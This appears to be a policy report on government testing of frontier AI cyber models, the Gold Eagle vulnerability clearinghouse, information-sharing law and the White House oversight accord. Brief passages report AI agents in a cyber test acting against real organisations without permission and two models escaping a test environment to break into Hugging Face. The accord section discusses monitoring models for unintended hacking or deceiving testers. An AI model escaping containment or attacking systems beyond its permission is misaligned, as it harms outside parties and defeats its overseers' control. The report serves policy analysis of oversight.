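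Mythos Preview's two versions completed The Last Ones in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement could partly be luck, because the samples are small and the plausible ranges for the true success rates overlap (11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, using 95% Wilson intervals, a standard statistical estimate). For a threshold, though, whether a model can finish at all may matter more than its exact success rate, because an attacker can try again.

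The scores also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, assuming a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows results on The Last Ones for runs of up to 100 million tokens. Because a model that fails a test may pass it with a higher token limit, an official threshold means little unless it specifies that limit.

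Testers also choose conditions that favour the model. Many of the versions that CAISI receives have reduced safeguards, and AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. These choices make sense for learning what a model could do for someone who stole it or got round its refusals, but they exaggerate what an ordinary user can get from the released product. Scores on AISI's undefended ranges also cannot predict what a model would achieve against a well-run bank.

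Such tests also carry risks. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters during such tests. After the incident, AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to Nolan. Without similar protections, a government that receives a model early could cause the harm its review is meant to prevent.

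The tests are also becoming too easy for some models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, according to AISI's researchers, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's evaluations. When several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show how they differ. The agencies behind the classified benchmark will have to keep adding harder tasks and work out how to compare new results with old ones.

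### What CAISI and AISI have agreed with developers

CAISI has testing agreements with five American developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI has since renegotiated those two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said in May that the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

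CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations dates from 5 May, before the June order, so it cannot measure how much developers have used the new framework. CAISI did not list the models or their scores. AISI reported studying more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, covering biology and chemistry as well as cyber.

The Commerce Department had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. Soon after the June order gave the NSA the decisive role, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, and according to other accounts CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser to ask that CAISI be free to continue. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites CAISI's public evaluations of models from the Chinese developer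 DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026, as examples of what outsiders would lose.

The NSA has more staff than CAISI and more experience of breaking into systems. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency able to test the top models thoroughly. The NSA also wants to use the models itself. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, "We want access to all the models", and Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying out Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that uses the models this way learns a great deal from early access, but it may also find it useful to keep a model, or a flaw the model discovers, from others for longer than public safety requires. Testing by CAISI, with published results, would provide some check on that.

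### The framework completed in August

Leaks from the August briefings also describe how a review is supposed to work. According to Axios, models stay in high-security environments for the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who uses them. A mixed group of officials, rather than one office, carries out the review. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, which gives testers a realistic product but leaves the developer little time to change it. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way.

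The administration has not published a list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Three weeks later, Kosiba mentioned many conversations with developers but did not name any of them. Defense One found nothing in his remarks to show that the programme was fully running or that anyone had submitted a model through it. The word "access" can also mean several things, from ordinary use of a company's online service to a copy of the model inside a government network.

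No one has publicly identified a model that went through the finished framework. Before it existed, officials put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, worked with Anthropic on stronger security before those models returned, and worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

Later reviews seem to have been stricter than the public terms suggest. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or say what legal power officials used. If officials can reject a model and developers comply, the process works much like the licensing that clause (c) disclaims. Without the names or the reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether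 developers agreed because the tests found a danger or because they feared further export controls.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for the framework's text. Mitchell quotes his argument that the Cyber Director's office and the agencies involved have no executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August, also asked for the complete framework within 20 business days.

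### Choosing the trusted partners

The purpose of early access under the order is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. It contains no criteria for choosing among these organisations and no procedure for applying.

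Giving more partners early access lets them find and fix flaws in their own systems, but it also creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse the model. A small hospital may need help more than a large bank, yet have no staff who can use the model or secure the hospital's account. Before the framework, developers mostly chose the partners themselves, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. Access was uneven even among government agencies. In April, the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview but CISA, which protects civilian agencies, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

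Joint selection could correct such gaps, because officials know which systems the country most depends on. It also lets them grant a valuable favour in secret. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Commercial favouritism is a more ordinary risk, since a month's head start gives a bank or security company an advantage over its competitors. Publishing the selection criteria, and later the names, would make either kind of abuse easier to detect without revealing how the test works.

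### A threshold that developers cannot see

A developer planning a model wants to know early whether the government will treat it as covered, because the answer affects its launch date, customer contracts and security. Cooley contrasts the American test, which is classified, with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. Theresa Payton, chief information officer in the George W. Bush White House, told Mitchell that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model "in the penalty box". A developer may ask officials about a particular model, but this helps only those who already have one to show.

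There are good reasons to hide the tasks themselves. A developer could train its model to do badly on a known test, or prepare it in ways that made the score meaningless, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA considers most serious. Neil Chilson, Koopman's colleague at the Abundance Institute, accepts a secret benchmark but objects to keeping the programme's rules secret. Officials could keep every task secret and still publish the types of skill they measure and a rough description of the threshold, such as completing an attack on a simulated corporate network without help.

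Rapid progress also makes the threshold for review hard to set. If officials keep it at the level of Mythos Preview, more models will cross it each month until ordinary products need review. If they raise it to follow the state of the art, as the leaked definition implies, a model that seemed dangerous in spring will no longer need review by winter, although it can do just as much damage. Raising the threshold makes sense only if defenders have meanwhile fixed the weaknesses that older models could exploit.

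### A new version every few weeks

If five developers each released a covered model every six weeks and gave the government the full 30 days to review it, each developer would have a model under review about 71% of the time. On an average day, officials would be reviewing three or four models and would need separate secure storage, logs and specialists for each.

Developers also improve models without renaming them. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can change its estimates considerably, and the version of Mythos Preview that first completed Cooling Tower was such an update. A rule that covers only new models would miss these improvements, but reviewers would be permanently busy if it covered every update. A workable compromise would be a short automatic retest after each significant update, with a full review only if the score jumps. The order allows this, since 30 days is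 a maximum.

### Models in use before anyone releases them

The order's timing is based on a planned release to partners, but a developer can use a model internally long before that to write code, run experiments or test other systems. If the model misbehaves or someone steals it during this period, a review scheduled for the end of development comes too late. According to OpenAI, two of its most advanced models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nolan reports that an unreleased model was involved.

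The framework may partly restrict internal use. Axios' sources said employees would have limited access to models during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would make the restriction one of the few official limits on internal use anywhere. But it would last at most 30 days and begin only when the model was almost finished.

Developers have informally shared some information from this earlier period. VandeHei reports that from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials learned of the progress months before any public warning because the companies chose to tell them. A framework could make such notice routine by asking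 developers to report when an internal test result crosses an agreed level, whether or not they plan a release.

### Open weights

A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are published. The August framework does not cover open models, and Axios reports that it also expressly avoids restricting them after release.

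Excluding open models fits the administration's wider policy. On the day of the briefing, Cairncross told the Black Hat conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Partners would still benefit from a head start on a model that will soon be free to everyone, although supporters of the exclusion can argue that staged access makes less sense in that case. Testing before release is also more valuable for an open model, because a mistake can't be undone afterwards. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models later.

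The delay matters because open models are close behind. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched what Opus 4.6 had achieved in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

### Developers and governments abroad

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose open models most worry US officials, have little reason to send an unreleased model to the NSA. US officials can test these models only after release, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. They can still use the results to warn users and track how quickly Chinese models are catching up with American ones, but defenders get no time to prepare before release. The review also delays American developers but not their Chinese competitors, which gives American developers a reason to decline it.

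Allied governments want early access to American models, but Axios reports that it is unclear whether the framework allows a foreign government to be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Conner says the framework might prevent developers from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its work depends on, and the United States would lose a second team of testers that publishes its findings. AISI agreed in May 2026 to exchange evaluation methods and findings with its Australian counterpart, so a restriction on Britain would affect Australia too.

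## How vulnerabilities found by AI are shared and repaired

Early access to a model protects people only after someone repairs the flaws it finds and users install the repairs. Finders usually report vulnerabilities through coordinated disclosure, telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. The practice is much older than AI. It depends on cooperation between the finder, the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and everyone who runs it. They often have no contract with one another.

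The June 2026 order added a federal clearinghouse to this route and gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with willing AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix flaws.

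### One flaw, from report to patch

Suppose a bank's engineers use a restricted AI model to check the software they depend on for vulnerabilities. Its output indicates that an attacker could take over a small open-source library for reading compressed data by using a specially built file. Three volunteers maintain the library, and several hundred commercial products contain a copy of it.

Several organisations may scan the same software library in the same week. The order directs the clearinghouse to "deconflict" such scans. A senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that this should stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that deconfliction can work only for "the people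 inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they want. She thought the clearinghouse could more realistically stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

Next, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and new. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), a presentation published by the Open Charge Alliance, an electric-vehicle charging group, describes how CISA normally does this. An analyst searches old cases and the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities numbered individually, then opens a case. The analyst asks the vendor to check the researcher's claim, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to CISA, Gold Eagle helps receive and validate reports and remove duplicates.

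Experts disagree about how much maintainers need this help. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. Moussouris sees real value in a body that validates and merges reports before maintainers see them. Removing duplicates would be useful even if Lorenc is right, because ten banks that run the same model on the same library may well find the same flaw and send the three volunteers ten correct reports of it.

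The private notice goes through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows anonymous reports. An analyst puts the finder in touch with the maintainers and helps them correspond. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle also discloses flaws through VINCE and does not replace existing disclosure programmes. A company reporting an attack in progress should still use the separate incident-reporting channels.

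Finders usually set a deadline so that a vendor cannot ignore them indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days for a repair. If the finder and vendor disagree, the finder can publish early. In November 2026 an independent researcher released exploit code for flaws in software from N-able, whose products let IT firms manage their customers' computers remotely. N-able briefly disabled access to the platform and issued an urgent fix (Jones, 2026, *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*). A clearinghouse might mediate such a dispute, but it could not stop the researcher from publishing.

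A government intermediary also raises the question of who decides when the vendor learns of a flaw, which Schlangen (2026) discusses in *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*. The NSA helps run the clearinghouse and also uses flaws that vendors don't know about to spy on foreign networks. US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to disclose a flaw the government has found or keep it for intelligence and other purposes. The June order does not mention this process or set a deadline for telling a vendor. A published rule requiring the clearinghouse to notify vendors within a few days would probably reassure companies more than a general promise of cooperation.

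The volunteers then have to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking the products that use their library. According to the official who spoke to The Record, a team of engineers from government and industry is supposed to sort the flaws by urgency and help fix them. Users sometimes write their own patches for old versions that the maintainers no longer support, and the clearinghouse could tell others about these patches.

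Finally, the patch has to reach customers' machines. Each of the several hundred vendors must find out that its product contains the library, add the new version and persuade its customers to update. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, partly because few vendors record which open-source code they use.

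Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. They can now use AI to produce an exploit within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. Vulnerability reports and patches therefore have to reach those affected quickly, and the reports have to stay private until a patch is ready. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to share vulnerabilities with those affected without leaks.

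Experts saw the most promise in this last step. Agencies know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are attacking, so they can tell a water company which of 50 patches to install first. If the company cannot patch an old industrial controller, the agency can suggest another way to protect it. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, has joined Gold Eagle to pass on such advice, and its members can also apply to take part directly (WaterISAC, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

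### When reports arrive faster than repairs

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. In a simple model, the figures that matter are *a*, the number of distinct, valid reports that arrive each week, and *b*, the number of repairs that maintainers finish each week. If *a* is larger than *b*, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* every week. A flaw that joins the end of the queue waits roughly as many weeks as the backlog divided by *b*.

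The following numbers are invented. Each row starts with an empty queue and runs for 26 weeks.

| Case (invented numbers) | Reports per week (*a*) | Repairs per week (*b*) | Backlog after 26 weeks | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30 | 520 | About 17 weeks |
| Better models double the reports | 100 | 30 | 1,820 | About 61 weeks |
| Maintainers finish a third more repairs | 50 | 40 | 260 | About 6.5 weeks |
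| Repairs keep pace with reports | 50 | 50 | 0 | No queue |

In this example, increasing repairs by a third halves the backlog. Doubling the number of reports more than triples it, though defenders also learn of more flaws. A clearinghouse would therefore lengthen the backlog if it only helped people find vulnerabilities, but would shorten it by taking work off maintainers, for example by merging duplicate reports or supplying a tested patch with the report.

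Setting priorities changes which flaws wait, but not *a* − *b*. If 5 of the 50 weekly reports are critical and maintainers always repair those first, critical flaws wait less than a week and the backlog contains only less serious ones. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of this kind at the Black Hat conference in August. CISA's June directive to federal agencies takes the same approach. A weakness of this approach is that Mythos Preview and similar models can combine several flaws into one attack, so a flaw that looks minor alone may still matter.

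The model also treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but AI changes both. AI can write patches as well as find flaws, though a maintainer still has to review each patch. Old programs may also eventually have few easy-to-find flaws left.

Few public counts of repairs exist. In April, Anthropic reported that under 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview had been fully patched. This was soon after the discoveries, and many maintainers could not yet have started work because Anthropic's contractors were still checking reports, so the figure is a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities are repaired each week. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful figures would be the number of distinct valid reports, the number of patches and the time until most users had installed them.

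### Doubts about the clearinghouse

A month after the launch, the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive doubted that Gold Eagle had enough staff. VINCE sends sorted reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the Software Engineering Institute that has handled disclosures for decades. Moussouris said the centre couldn't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could then wait weeks or months to be read, and part of the queue would have moved from the maintainers to the government.

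Collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place also creates a target for intruders. Someone who broke into VINCE could learn about weaknesses in many products at once. The clearinghouse can reduce this danger by storing fewer details and deleting exploit code once a vendor has confirmed the flaw, but analysts need some of those details to recognise duplicate reports.

The Treasury's leadership drew the same objection as its role in the testing framework, that it has little experience in the field. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice. Moussouris replied that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and vendors had built with CERT and CISA over many years. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and its relationships with infrastructure operators than create another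 body. CISA still does much of the practical work. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes the clearinghouse as a tool inside CISA's existing VINCE platform, so the Treasury's role matters less to someone who only wants to report a flaw.

Several industry projects offer to do similar work, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Stamos argues that the private sector is doing well enough for the government to stay out. Lorenc expects most finders to keep reporting flaws directly to the vendor or maintainer, and to use the federal route for those that need national coordination. That division seems sensible if the projects can recognise one another's reports. Otherwise, four bodies could each remove duplicates from their own lists and still send the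 same flaw to the same volunteers.

### Defenders' access to restricted models

Defenders can find flaws early only if they can use models at least as good as the attackers'. Some get direct access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's access levels for vetted users, or selection as trusted partners under the June order.

The clearinghouse gives defenders indirect access to closed models. The senior official who briefed reporters at the launch said it would use these models, including Mythos, to look for vulnerabilities. A small town's water company could then benefit from a scan without an account, a specialist or a secure place to run the model. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared findings could help local governments and other small operators that lack the means to find flaws themselves.

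On 10 August, California Governor Gavin Newsom announced a programme that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator recommends that the companies it supervises check whether they need to find and repair flaws faster, but it has not set up a scanning service.

Access to a closed model can also end suddenly. The June export controls cut off access to Mythos and Fable 5 for some weeks, yet officials were presenting Mythos as one of the clearinghouse's tools a month after imposing them. A defender who builds a repair programme around one restricted model needs a substitute in case the developer or the government withdraws it. An open-weight model could be that substitute, though attackers can use it just as freely.

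### Britain's pilots and the Cyber Shield

The British government announced on 12 October 2026 that two pilots testing frontier models on its own systems had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities and to detect possible threats. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) adds that the government will extend the programme to protect public services and support longer-term use of AI across the public sector.

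This is a better measure than a count of discoveries because it includes repairs, but it is still hard to interpret. The announcement's summary refers to "vulnerabilities" and its main text to "potential" ones. The announcement also doesn't break the total down by severity, so readers can't tell how many were flaws that would let an attacker take over a server and how many were lesser problems, such as unlocked settings pages. The government did not compare the total with what ordinary scanning tools would have found.

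In the pilots, the government scanned its own systems and could tell the staff who run them to make repairs. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, usually has to persuade outside vendors and volunteers. The results are therefore good evidence that a public body can use AI to fix weaknesses in its own systems, but weak evidence that a national scheme would do the same for private companies.

The NCSC plans a much larger project called Cyber Shield, described in July 2026, in which AI agents would defend networks across the country. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks as they happened. Each organisation would control the agents on its own network, and these agents would securely exchange information with those on other networks. The NCSC also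 wants to scan critical British internet addresses for exposed flaws and to block known malicious websites automatically on a national scale.

If the system worked, an attack on one hospital could lead to protection for others within minutes, but mistakes would spread just as quickly. If an agent wrongly judged a supplier's website to be malicious, an automatic block might cut off every hospital that used the site. This is presumably one reason the NCSC's list of requirements includes AI that is reliable and can explain its decisions, and the NCSC wants each organisation to keep control.

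The NCSC concedes that the project "faces significant delivery challenges" and needs the help of frontier developers and infrastructure companies. It plans to run small trials among defenders in government and critical infrastructure before developing commercial services. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ expects the hardest part to be getting these groups to share intelligence that others trust and can act on. When the NCSC published the plan, it and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were still working out how partners could join.

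### Legal protection for sharing

A company that tells others about a flaw or an attack takes some legal risk. Customers might sue, a regulator might use the report as evidence of poor security, or competition authorities might object to rivals exchanging information. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it protects companies from liability when they share information under its terms, and exempts the sharing from antitrust law and the information from public-records requests. Companies must remove personal information before sharing it.

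The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Indicators include information that describes a security vulnerability, so many reports to Gold Eagle should qualify. The act does not specifically mention AI. Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing text could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to ask lawyers whether the act covers everything they do with Gold Eagle, and suggests that a contract might fill any gaps.

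Congress let the law lapse when its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It restored the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The law lapsed again for a few days before a spending bill signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). Another stopgap bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the law again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

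Most of the people involved want a longer renewal. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress for ten years, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) notes that the House version of the annual defence bill included such an extension and the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government contact with social media companies about users' posts. He objects mainly to past work on disinformation by the agency CISA. He will soon give up the chair, and Maggie Hassan, the Democrat expected to succeed him, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

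The Congressional Research Service warned that sharing might collapse without the law, and at Gold Eagle's launch a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law expired. But Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of lapses and short renewals, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Existing members of his alliance already trust one another and have agreements in place, so a clearinghouse that needs new participants is more exposed to the uncertainty than an established group.

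Some companies worry that reporting a flaw could have consequences the law may not protect them from. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws to Gold Eagle, especially flaws with no fix. He cited SolarWinds, the software company that Russian spies used to reach its customers. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about the company's security, and dropped the case two years later. That case may make other security chiefs hesitate to describe an unrepaired flaw in writing.

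Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which carries out the 2015 act, lets computers exchange warnings directly. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server that receives indicators, such as the addresses of malicious websites, and can also send them. Government agencies supply most of the indicators. In September 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared by 93%. The inspector general attributed much of the drop to one important federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. CISA also lacked a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

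The act was fully in force throughout those years, so its protections were not enough to sustain the programme. The dependence on one large contributor is especially relevant to Gold Eagle, which could seem active while one frontier developer sends it reports but receive very few if that developer leaves. Other public services that defenders rely on have also shrunk. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities in its public database. He blamed smaller budgets and staffs.

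### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery did not fit the usual route from finder to maintainer, and the companies had told the US government before announcing it. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

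A weakness in a widely used cryptographic algorithm affects every product that relies on the algorithm, and no maintainer can repair its mathematics the way they could repair a flaw in a software library. Organisations have to replace the algorithm, which can take years because it may be built into bank cards, industrial equipment and old software. In this case replacements already exist. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

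Governments began to prepare before the announcement. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cyber agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. This gave the public a second official opinion on a claim the companies would not explain, although Britain had learned of it through the American government. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

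Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* relays a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The joint statement does not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

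A pause would give defenders more time and limit how many people know the methods. It would help less if another laboratory were close to the same result, and two companies had already reached such results separately. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

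The NSA's two roles make its request harder to judge. The agency has good reason to want the weak algorithms replaced before others learn how to attack them, but a method known only to it and two American companies could also help it read foreign communications. Publishing the names of the affected algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first, but also show attackers where to look. Outside engineers can check whether the companies meet their target of switching in the first half of 2027, because a public website reveals which algorithms it supports, but they have no comparable way to check whether the research has slowed.

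## The September 2026 accord and the reporting of incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell the government about the cryptographic weaknesses before telling the public. Earlier in the autumn, the White House had begun trying to make this kind of openness, and the internal checks behind it, routine. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short list of promises about how the companies will oversee their own models. A task force has since set dates for the promises and told developers to report incidents.

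The name comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord covers the frontier models of 2026, whether or not any of them is superintelligent in the older sense of far exceeding human ability.

### How the accord began

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about a pact the week before the signing, during a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea at the dinner and then wrote the draft. In May, he was one of the executives who spoke to Trump shortly before the White House called off the signing of its cyber order.

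The head of one of the companies covered by the accord wrote the draft. The accord went from an idea to a signed document in about a week, whereas NIST took a year to write its cybersecurity framework. That left little time to settle technical questions, and the accord mostly describes who should check whom.

### Four layers of checks

Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in turn:

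- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
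- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose the hypothetical model Heron starts sending requests to a stranger's server during testing. A monitoring program should raise an alarm. The internal team should confirm that the program catches such behaviour reliably and that engineers have closed the gap that allowed it. The external auditor should examine the controls without relying on the company's word. The board committee should receive reports from all three, so that an executive who wants to meet a launch date cannot hide the incident from the directors.

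Large listed companies in the United States already oversee their accounts in much this way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside accounting firm examines them, and independent directors on an audit committee hear from both sets of auditors. Unlike the accord, the accounting system also has a law that requires this arrangement, published standards for what the auditor should test, and a regulator that inspects the auditing firms.

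The accord adds coverage of training. The June 2026 order deals with the weeks before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, by which time the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. A company that keeps to the accord would monitor the model throughout that earlier period.

The accord leaves much of the rest undefined. It sets no capability level at which a company must pause training or delay a release, so a developer could detect a dangerous ability, record it and carry on. It does not specify the external auditor's qualifications or how much the auditor may see or publish. Nor does it define "independent", which matters most for the board committee. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

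Companies are supposed to build internal controls that monitor "key areas", but nobody had fully defined those areas by early December, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on Semafor. The accord mentions cyber, biological and chemical risks, so those are the minimum, but it is open to argument whether a company must also monitor for, say, a model that deceives its testers.

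All four layers also report within the company. Even the outside auditor reports its findings to the board, and no layer requires anyone to tell the government or the public about a failure.

### Who signed

Four chief executives signed: Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Elon Musk also signed, as did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on behalf of that company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent the day at its developer conference.

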